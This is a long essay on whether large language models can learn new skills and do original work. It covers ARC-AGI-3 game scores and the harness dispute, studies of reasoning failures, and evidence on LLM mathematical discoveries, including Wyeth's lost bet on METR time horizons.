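An unfamiliar computer game is a quicker and cheaper way to test whether an LLM can learn something new than a two-month trial in an unfamiliar job. A person can often work out the game's rules within minutes, and software can count every move. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of tests, thinks intelligence is this kind of learning.

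### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. If one person reaches a certain standard at a card game after ten games and another reaches it after a thousand, the first has shown more intelligence, unless she had already spent years playing a similar game. Chen and colleagues' two chess masters are equally skilled, but by this definition the one who learned faster is more intelligent.

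In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet suggests using a brand-new problem to tell a student who understands a subject from one who has memorised three years of exam questions. He calls coping with small departures from familiar cases "local generalization", and coping with truly new situations from little or no data "extreme generalization". A neural network learning to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error might need millions of launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

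Chollet thinks LLMs have only the local kind. On his account, they have memorised millions of small text-processing programs, which they can blend and reuse, but they cannot solve even an easy problem if it has no direct equivalent in their training data. New puzzles can test this claim.

### A game with no instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize runs Chollet's tests. In ARC-AGI-2, announced in March 2025, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, announced a year later, replaced the puzzles with games.

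One of these games, tu93 in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, how the guards behave or what counts as winning. An LLM receives each frame of the game as text, chooses an action and sees the next frame. To get through the maze, it has to learn to move, discover the rules of combat and predict where the patrols will be.

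The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because a player who needs fewer actions has learned from less experience of the game. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, presumably because many testers got stuck or took more actions than the baseline.

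### From less than 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. The best entry in a contest that ended in November 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the contest used a different set of puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 was much harder for LLMs at first, but they then improved even faster. The scores below come from the report on GPT-6 Astra and from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and list of results.

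| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also scored more than 97% on ARC-AGI-3. The list of scores doesn't give the test conditions for each one, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the higher of that model's two figures, 99.9% and 62.7%. The November scores are therefore probably comparable with the higher figure.

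High scores on ARC-AGI-2 were a poor predictor of high scores on ARC-AGI-3. Three models released in the autumn scored 78.1%, 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, but 5.81%, 2.55% and 72.44%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-3's games. Different test conditions may explain some of this, but a modular theorist would expect a similar pattern. ARC Prize designed the games to require exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, so a model that is weak at any one of these may do badly even if it is good at the puzzles.

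### Two scores for one model

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a test.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

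OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised the conversation when it grew too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. With the changed settings, it completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the official harness. OpenAI ran this comparison and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize later compared two harnesses on games it doesn't publish and also found a large difference.

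Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

At these settings, the better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the worse one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter.

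Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. For comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the right figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, because both come from the Standard harness. Many news stories, including one by TNW, compared 99.9% with 7.8% and so credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. But for judging whether Astra can learn the games at all, 99.9% seems the better figure, because the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who couldn't would probably have done badly too.

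Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view, that the top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. Chollet had already given a more lenient rule after OpenAI complained in July. According to The Decoder, he objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every user of a company's models. He admitted that comparisons might be less equal if companies used different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately.

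The lower score still matters because an LLM that keeps notes instead of learning as it works needs to be able to decide what to write down. The Standard harness leaves that decision to the model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra was evidently much better at working out a game than at leaving itself instructions for continuing it.

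### What the games measure

With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need many more actions than a person. It found instead that once the leading models understood how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do.

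This is strong evidence against Chollet's claim that LLMs are helpless with new problems, because a system that could only retrieve memorised answers would have none for an unpublished game. But the score counts only experience gained within the game, while Chollet's definition also takes account of the knowledge and experience a player starts with. Astra started with its training on a vast amount of text, and people start with years of moving around in the world. Nobody has a good way to measure the two on the same scale.

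Unpublished games can also resemble published ones. ARC Prize lets anyone play 25 of its games, and a company could write thousands more in the same style for its models to practise on. If one of those models then succeeded on the unpublished games, that would still show that it can learn a new maze, but would be weaker evidence that it can learn a new kind of task. The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's success at a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. OpenAI notes that the game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel, so it probably wasn't entirely unfamiliar.

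When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are much narrower than that, because their goals are fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Few jobs are like this. For example, a sales pitch that worked once may fail with the same customer a few days later.

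### Two studies of failure

Success at one kind of unfamiliar task doesn't show how LLMs fail at others. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied such failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules don't change as the stack grows, but the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

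The study compared models that reason step by step before answering with similar models that don't. Reasoning didn't help on the easiest puzzles but clearly helped on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

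A sudden collapse can come from an accumulation of small errors as well as from the limit of a shallow ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, it will solve the seven-disc puzzle (127 moves) 88% of the time, the ten-disc puzzle (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and the fifteen-disc puzzle (32,767 moves) almost never. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly might also make a mistake while writing out a thousand moves.

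Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made two further objections. Some of the longest answers came close to the maximum length the models could write, and some of those stopped and described the pattern instead. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution at the larger sizes in the study, but models still got no credit when they failed to solve it. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves, models did well.

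These replies weaken the conclusion that the models couldn't reason about the puzzles. They don't explain why models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why they sometimes went wrong after a few moves of a solvable river crossing but got much further in the Tower of Hanoi. The models may have done better at the Tower of Hanoi because its solutions are widely available online. This would support Chollet's view that familiarity affects an LLM's performance more than difficulty does.

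*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) looked for a different failure, in which a model explains a concept correctly but can't use it. A few questions can test a student's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can explain what a slant rhyme is can usually spot one. If LLMs misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model could answer all the same questions correctly without understanding the concept.

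The study covered concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. LLMs nearly always defined them correctly, but they often failed to pick out examples, write new ones, or edit a text to fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Some of these failures don't necessarily show a lack of understanding. People can define a sonnet without being able to write one, and LLMs may struggle with rhyme for the same reason they struggle with the letters in "strawberry", since they receive words as tokens rather than as letters or sounds. But the study also asked models to judge examples they had written, and their verdicts were often inconsistent with what they had written. That result is harder to explain in these ways because it doesn't depend on comparing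 models with people.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a newer model can work out a rule and then apply it over many moves, at least when it retains a memory of what it was doing, but they don't come from a repeat of either study.

### Changing the question

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argues that testers should check whether a model can still solve a problem after they change it slightly, which accuracy on a fixed set of questions doesn't show. One of her examples comes from another Apple study. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." Their size is irrelevant, so the total is 190, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. All the models in the study did substantially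 worse when the problems included irrelevant details like this.

Testing models on several versions of each question can reveal very different abilities behind the same accuracy score. Suppose two models each get 90% of answers right on 100 problems, with four versions of every problem. The first understands 90 of the problems and gets every version of them right. The second has a 10% chance of getting any version of any problem wrong, so it gets all four versions right for only about 66 problems. The first is the better choice for someone who needs a model to handle new versions of a problem.

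Changing a question can also reveal that a model was right for the wrong reason. The Yale Review essay describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often put rulers next to malignant ones. A tester could catch this by photographing the same lesion with and without the ruler. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and Mitchell thinks AI researchers should adopt their methods.

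The variations have to be new, since a model may answer a well-known one correctly only because developers patched that failure. Chollet recalls that for some months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers. It was repeating the answer to a trick question, common on the internet, in which both weigh one kilo. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, developers later patched failures like this one at a time, which improved the model's answers to known trick questions without fixing the underlying problem.

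Researchers should test people on the same variations they give to models. If an irrelevant detail also fools a third of schoolchildren, being fooled by it isn't a weakness specific to machines. When a model succeeds on one version of a task and fails on another, the success still counts as evidence of ability, but the failure narrows down which ability it could be.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains failure

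When an LLM fails at a variation of a task, critics often say the variation was outside its training distribution, meaning too different from the examples the model learned from. This can be a good explanation, but it is easy to misuse.

It is hard to decide what counts as inside the training distribution, and the claim that LLMs only recombine human writing has the same problem. If every possible recombination of the training data counts, almost nothing is outside, but if only close copies count, LLMs routinely succeed outside it. A critic who picks the definition after seeing the result can fit it to any success or failure, so it doesn't explain why the model succeeded or failed.

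The idea that models fail on tasks unlike published text can explain their failures only if it predicts them. A critic could rank 50 new tasks by how closely they resemble published text before testing a model, then check whether its success rate fell steadily as the resemblance decreased. The ranking should also predict success better than one based on how hard people find the tasks, or it adds nothing.

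Some users of LLMs think instead that the models usually fail because they don't know enough about what the user wants and has already tried. If so, a long and careful briefing should fix the problem. A briefing should help much less if the model failed because the task was too new, unless the briefing effectively teaches the task. But somebody has to write the briefing, and working out what it should contain may be most of the job.

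ARC-AGI-3 was a fair test of the unfamiliarity explanation. If Chollet's account was right, LLMs would fail at games that were new to them and easy for people, and in May 2026 they did. By September, Astra was succeeding. Defenders of the account could reply that such games had become familiar by then. But they would be explaining the result only in hindsight unless they also predicted which games, still easy for people, the next model will fail at.

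### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Looking inside a network is another way to predict where it will fail, because networks can give the same outputs for different reasons. Similarly, two spreadsheets can calculate the same tax for a company even if one keeps the tax rate in a single cell and the other repeats it in 200 formulas. When the rate changes, the second spreadsheet may give wrong totals because someone missed a formula while updating it.

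Vafa and three colleagues looked for this kind of difference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, including in systems it hadn't seen. An astronomer could predict orbits from their shapes, which Johannes Kepler described without knowing what caused them, or from the force that Isaac Newton used to explain them. That force grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance between them, and the same law covers tides and falling apples.

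To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law, but it predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, the one they got was nothing like Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The network seemed to have learned a collection of rules of thumb that worked for orbits and very little else.

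Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley found a similar contrast in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They started with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull. The researchers then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures, and compared the two kinds by changing one connection at a time.

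In the evolved skull network, a change might open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest intact. In the trained network, changes tended to warp several parts of the picture at once. The researchers call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because what should be one piece of knowledge is scattered, as in the spreadsheet with 200 copies of the tax rate, and entangled because things that should be separate are mixed up. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things.

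Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures only because they liked the look of them, yet their choices produced better organised networks than training towards an exact target, which produced disordered ones. This is surprising for the argument about impressiveness, because it suggests that selecting for what people find appealing doesn't have to produce a disordered network. However, the two methods also differed in other ways, and Picbreeder's visitors weren't trying to make a network seem clever.

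The planetary network was far smaller than a leading LLM and had learned only orbits, and the picture networks were tiny. The two experiments show that accurate output can coexist with poor internal organisation. Because none of these networks was trained on text, the results can't settle whether the same is true of an LLM trained on thousands of explanations of gravity.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

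The best evidence on the other side comes from actual LLMs. The experiment with unnamed functions that Demski cited comes from a 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues, *Connecting the Dots*. In another experiment, the researchers trained an LLM on statements that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. No single statement identified the city, but after training the LLM could say that it was Paris, without seeing the distances again or reasoning step by step.

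This is difficult to do by looking things up, because none of the new training examples contained the answer. The LLM must have combined many of them into one fact, in a form it could use to answer a different kind of question. But the method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts. The LLMs in the study were much larger than the planetary network, though they are now old.

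The two results are compatible. The LLM had already learned about Paris and had to identify it as the unnamed city, whereas the planetary network had no concept of force and would have had to form one. This fits Benson-Tilsen's answer to Demski and suggests that networks recognise a familiar concept in new data more easily than they form a new one.

LLMs can also write a rule down and check it, which the planetary network could not do. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player uses controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured parts. Astra invented a compact notation for the game, and its notes listed the length of each part, the position of each control and the order of the next few changes. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in the maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

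Those programs contain explicit rules that anyone can read and test, even if the network that wrote them is disordered. The people who played the game had no such tools, so this part of the evidence is about what Astra can do with a computer. But a system that detects errors in its predictions and corrects the rule can make up for a lot of disorder inside the network.

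## Whether language models have done original work that matters

Proving an open conjecture would be stronger evidence of an LLM's intelligence than winning a new computer game, because the game's designer already knows how to win, while nobody knows how to prove the conjecture. Wyeth's *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025) made original work the crucial test, and claimed that as of February 2025 LLMs had "never done anything important".

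He meant that language models hadn't proved a theorem anyone cared about, written anything people would want to read a year later, or made a new connection in any science. He didn't count specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because small teams of very able people with computers can often solve a narrow problem.

A commenter asked Wyeth what he would think if an LLM became the main contributor to a paper in theoretical physics or pure mathematics by the following winter. Wyeth replied that this would completely change his mind, provided the results were true and at least somewhat novel and interesting.

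### Why original work is harder to fake

An LLM can't copy a proof that nobody has written, and a confident tone doesn't help much if experts or a program will check every step. A new proof is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence than a good essay on the French Revolution.

A result can look original when it isn't. The LLM may have found the answer in an obscure paper that the user had never seen. This can save a researcher months, but it is literature search. The user may also have unknowingly supplied the main idea while correcting the LLM's mistakes.

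Recombining known ideas is harder to classify as original work. If an LLM proves an open conjecture by applying a known technique from another field, the theorem is new even though the technique isn't. Mathematicians publish many papers of this kind, and people don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Such a proof is good evidence that the LLM can choose and adapt methods, but weaker evidence that it could invent one.

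An LLM can also make thousands of guesses until an automatic check confirms one. The result may be new and important, but how much it shows about the LLM depends on how good the guesses were.

### Most people would fail too

The commenter who asked about the physics paper also objected that almost no humans pass Wyeth's test. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about revolutionary discoveries. The commenter added that all human brains have similar hardware and software, so it might take very few new insights to close the gap between people who make discoveries and people who don't.

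Wyeth answered that LLMs contain far more knowledge than any person has, which makes their lack of discoveries more surprising. He also argued that they fell short of ordinary people, since he didn't see them completing a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. When he asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to review the literature in his own field, its mistakes made the review unusable.

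Bayes' rule shows how much his first answer matters. If only 1% of generally intelligent people make a discovery, failing to make one multiplies the odds of general intelligence by about 0.99, which is almost no change. But suppose that 90% of generally intelligent minds with an LLM's knowledge, and as many users asking them questions, would make one. Failure then multiplies the odds by about 0.1. (These percentages are invented, and both calculations assume that a system without general intelligence would never succeed.)

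The commenter thought knowledge was the wrong comparison, because a researcher also gets years of guidance and feedback. To find out whether an LLM could do original work, someone would have to give it a similar education, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and repeat this hundreds of times in different fields. That seems too much to require before drawing any conclusion, but it is a good reason not to treat failure as decisive, and success would be much more informative.

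### Wyeth's explanation and the mistake in it

In this post Wyeth suspected that LLMs lack some parts of intelligence. He thought they probably couldn't learn efficiently from the information they were given, keep learning between conversations, or plan coherently over long periods. He didn't expect developers to supply these abilities just by making models better at what they already do.

He pictured LLMs' knowledge as a fine net. Almost every question falls through a hole, but usually close to some strand, and the LLM answers by applying the kind of thinking found there. On this picture, LLMs do more than repeat text, because they can generalise a little way from human writing, but original work lies too far from any strand.

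He blamed next-token training and the fixed amount of computation a model can do for each token. He concluded that models could hardly deliberate across several tokens.

A commenter found a mistake in this. An LLM processes each token through a stack of layers, and at later tokens it can use the intermediate results from earlier ones. Training therefore rewards it for working out things that will be useful a hundred tokens later. For example, a model that has to multiply 84 by 53 can start the calculation while writing the opening words of its answer. Wyeth agreed and said the correction invalidated a "fairly load-bearing" part of his model.

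Another commenter then showed that he had conceded too much. A model can use results it computed at earlier tokens, but information has to move up a layer each time it passes to a later token. A chain of silent computation therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is.

Writing removes this limit, because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. In a model with 100 layers, reasoning that the model doesn't write down can pass through at most 100 layers. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that reasoning can pass through up to 100,000 layers.

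After these corrections, Wyeth's argument rested mainly on his doubts about written reasoning. He suspected that too much is lost when a rich thought becomes a string of symbols, and that nobody knew how to train a model to write things that would help it think. He expected reinforcement learning to produce better coding assistants, but not discoveries.

Another reader thought Wyeth was relying too much on the poor record of reinforcement learning. Earlier systems had to learn every step of a task by trial and error, the reader argued, but an LLM already knows how to do most of the steps and might only need to learn to combine them. The reader turned out to be more accurate about the next year than Wyeth. In late 2025, Wyeth said that he had underestimated how far models that reason in writing could scale.

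### The first disputed cases

In reply to Wyeth's post, Demski repeated a story he had heard about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. After searching the internet without success, the chemist asked an LLM, which suggested a cause and a change to the set-up that fixed the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it came from a website, but he couldn't find it anywhere, even once he knew what to look for.

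If the story is true, the LLM probably worked out the answer from related chemistry. But the story is second-hand, and failing to find a source doesn't prove there isn't one. Demski drew only the weak conclusion that LLMs had produced more than zero new scientific insights, and started a discussion to collect better examples.

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's o1-pro had produced a new idea for immunotherapy. He is an expert, but he is also a keen supporter of OpenAI who tests its models early. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the idea worked.

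Another example was an "AI co-scientist" that gave a research team five hypotheses. One matched an explanation the team had confirmed but not published, and another was new to the team, which thought it worth investigating. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because if experts would find 20 hypotheses plausible, a system that picked five at random would include the right one a quarter of the time. A commenter later found that the team had already published a related finding and had given it to the system.

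Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a new cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, a result that anyone can check. A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line, in a grid with three possible values in each dimension. The eight-dimensional grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. FunSearch used an LLM to write millions of programs and built on those that did best. A few of the programs produced the new set.

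The result wasn't trivial, since mathematicians were already interested in the problem and, according to a participant in Demski's discussion, people who tried other LLMs and methods found the result hard to reproduce. But the LLM was one part of a larger system built to search for programs, and a critic noted that no stream of further theorems had followed. The same participant had also used LLM-written programs to solve open problems in combinatorial design, but admitted that people could probably have solved those by trying several existing methods.

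LLMs suggested an interesting conjecture for a paper by the mathematician Robert Ghrist and two colleagues, Gould and Lopez, and found a clearer proof of it than the one the researchers had written. However, the researchers had proved the result first, and they picked the LLM's proof from among many wrong ones. One reply also questioned whether the result was new.

A commenter argued that the LLMs still deserved some credit. Mathematicians often reach an insight by coming up with five half-formed ideas and rejecting four. If an LLM produces the ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, both have contributed to the insight. People who give the person all the credit until an LLM can do everything alone will think the ability appeared suddenly, when it had been growing for some time.

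This is right about credit, but the two jobs give different evidence. If one in 100 of an LLM's proofs is good, a mathematician who can recognise the good one may find the LLM valuable. The same LLM working alone would be wrong 99% of the time and couldn't identify the good proofs.

Wyeth said the paper changed his mind slightly. He had tried using LLMs for his own research, and found that they always seemed almost useful without ever becoming useful. He would have found it much more convincing if mathematicians using LLMs had started to outdo those who didn't.

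### Stronger results in mathematics

When Wyeth published his test, one reader objected that nobody had spent a large sum, such as $10 million or more, trying to get discoveries out of an LLM. Wyeth doubted that this explained the lack of results. He thought people would have heard of a success by then, because so many were using LLMs and a discovery would bring its finders so much acclaim.

A few months later, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve, which also has LLMs write and improve programs, had made progress on an open problem about arranging spheres and found a faster way to multiply small matrices. Wyeth said he had expected DeepMind to try something like this but hadn't expected it to work so well. He became much less certain about the limits of LLMs, though he couldn't tell how much insight the LLM had contributed because the problems seemed to suit an exhaustive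 search.

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a case with very little search. He and a colleague needed to show that a certain quantity couldn't stay extremely close to 1 for long. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave a confident answer, but he could see it was wrong and explained why. After half an hour of such exchanges, GPT-5 suggested studying a particular function, which worked. Aaronson thought he and his colleague would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two, and that GPT-5 might have seen something similar in its training text. But he would have called the idea clever if a student had suggested it.

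Aaronson later added that the trick should have been obvious, and that a person had found a better one, which also settled a question the paper had left open. Wyeth was less impressed after this and wondered whether GPT-5 had slowed the research by making it easy to publish too early. That seems harsh, since a colleague who suggests a correct proof has helped even if someone else later finds a better one. The case is still limited evidence of independent research, because Aaronson chose the problem and spotted the errors.

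OpenAI later reported a result that it said its researchers had contributed nothing to. A LessWrong reader thought this made the result a clearer case than earlier ones, and that it seemed to settle a problem someone cared about, but warned that OpenAI had a strong incentive to promote its models. Another reader thought LLMs could now sometimes solve problems that were "not too hard in retrospect" by using well-known techniques where it wasn't obvious they would work.

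Hindsight makes this hard to judge. Experts who see a solution often think they would have tried the same thing, as Weizenbaum's readers did once he had explained ELIZA. It helps to ask how many experts worked on the problem before it was solved, and for how long. A conjecture that ten specialists failed to prove over 20 years wasn't easy, even if the proof is short, but one that nobody had seriously attempted may have been easy.

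OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In September 2026 it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. According to TNW, they include a proof, for one class of geometric objects, of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof almost rules out a mistake in the reasoning. But it doesn't show that the theorem is new or important, and someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

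One correct, new proof of a result that mathematicians had wanted would make Wyeth's 2025 claim out of date. With so many manuscripts and machine-checked proofs, it would be surprising if none qualified. This is evidence of more than fluent writing, but it is weaker evidence of the ability to invent concepts that other mathematicians adopt, which Benson-Tilsen had predicted LLMs would rarely do.

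### Research outside mathematics

Models' work in biology and chemistry is harder to judge because checking an idea takes experiments. If a model proposes hundreds of ideas and a laboratory can test only ten, a success may owe a lot to the scientists who chose the ten.

An LLM's contribution can also be unclear. Researchers have used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. But that model had learned from genetic sequences instead of human writing, so its success is weak evidence about LLMs. Another group combined models that handle text and images with a statistical search method and laboratory robots. In three months the system explored more than 900 catalyst recipes, and the best was 9.3 times as cost-effective. The robots and the search method could account for much of that result.

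AI research is a better subject for a test, because an LLM can run the experiments on a computer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

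Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge work that competes with their own harshly, though these researchers also understood the questions best. A modular theorist would expect this pattern, since writing and running an experiment may require different abilities from deciding which experiment would answer the question. That difference is often harder to see in mathematics, because a conjecture already specifies what would count as an answer.

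### The attempts nobody hears about

Scientists and companies mostly keep quiet about their failures. In 2025 Wyeth suspected that the vast majority of attempts to make discoveries with LLMs had failed, and that the public heard only about the few that had succeeded.

Suppose a system with real mathematical ability would solve 10% of the problems people give it, and a system without that ability would solve 0.1% by luck. The table shows how likely each is to solve at least one problem.

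| Problems tried | With the ability | Without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 20 |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 1.2 |

A reader who hears only that an LLM has solved an open problem can't tell which row applies. The success is very strong evidence of ability if people tried one problem, but almost worthless if they tried 2,000. If the reader also learned that the other 1,999 attempts had failed, the full set of results would be evidence against ability, because a system with the ability should have solved about 200.

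The best remedy is for testers to choose the problems and set the budget beforehand, then report every result. Otherwise, it helps to know how many problems the developers tried. The 722 manuscripts are too many to dismiss as one lucky guess, but their number alone doesn't give a success rate. An AI company can afford far more attempts than a university department, so it might solve more problems with a model that is no better.

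Selection matters more for some claims than for others. Wyeth said that LLMs had *never* done anything important, and one real discovery refutes that, however many failures came before it. But the number of failures does matter for predicting how an LLM will do on the next problem.

Some successes also go unreported. A chemist who fixes a synthesis with an LLM's help has no particular reason to write a paper about it, and may not want to mention the LLM if he does. A reader commenting on another of Wyeth's posts, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, pointed out that few laboratories had yet had time to work out how to use the latest models, and thought people might not know if one of those models could already make discoveries.

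### The bet Wyeth lost

Wyeth also bet on a more easily measured prediction. He staked $250 that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, would level off before it reached eight hours. His opponent was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of superintelligence before 2030.

He expected progress to stall somewhere between four and 16 hours, because he thought tasks of that length require a system to build a sophisticated model of the problem. He also thought much of the recent progress was an illusion created by training on the benchmarks and by LLMs seeming useful. He believed METR was good enough at its job for this to become apparent before the eight-hour mark.

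METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Wyeth conceded the bet. He said he had expected for a couple of months that he would lose, but that the score still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly.

Ruthenis, who thinks general intelligence is all or nothing, had been willing to bet on Kokotajlo's side because he expected LLMs to pass eight hours without becoming generally intelligent. He argued that an LLM might retrieve a stored template for the solution where a person would need to form a new model of the problem, and he didn't know at what length of task this would stop working. The result therefore counts against Wyeth's prediction of a plateau, but is consistent with both Ruthenis's view and the view that LLMs are generally intelligent.

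The result also concerns particular tasks, mostly in software and research. METR (2026) notes that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, but that those for using a computer by sight are 40–100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon for software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

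Twelve hours is also short for original research. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, Wyeth guessed that inventing an important new idea takes at least a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. Even if time horizons measured research ability perfectly, Opus 4.6's time horizon would have to double almost four times to reach 167 hours.

### What Wyeth revised

Wyeth had begun to change his mind before he lost. In late 2025 he wrote that AI companies seemed able to consistently turn money into capabilities, and that he had been too sceptical about reinforcement learning. He suspected that his reasoning had been distorted by his hope that technical obstacles would stop the companies.

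He still saw no very convincing original insights from LLMs, and allowed that his earlier view might prove right. He considered long sequences of decisions, such as those in a Pokémon game, their greatest weakness by far. But he said that if he had to bet, he would bet against his earlier view.

When he conceded in 2026, he said he thought it more likely than not that very powerful AI would arrive very soon, though he remained highly uncertain. The bet was one reason for the change, but not the main one. He thought the predictions in his February 2025 post were probably wrong, but that some related ones had held up, such as his prediction that it would be difficult to get models to reason in "neuralese", where they pass their internal states forward instead of writing words. He promised to explain the change more fully. He also added a note to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*,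 saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

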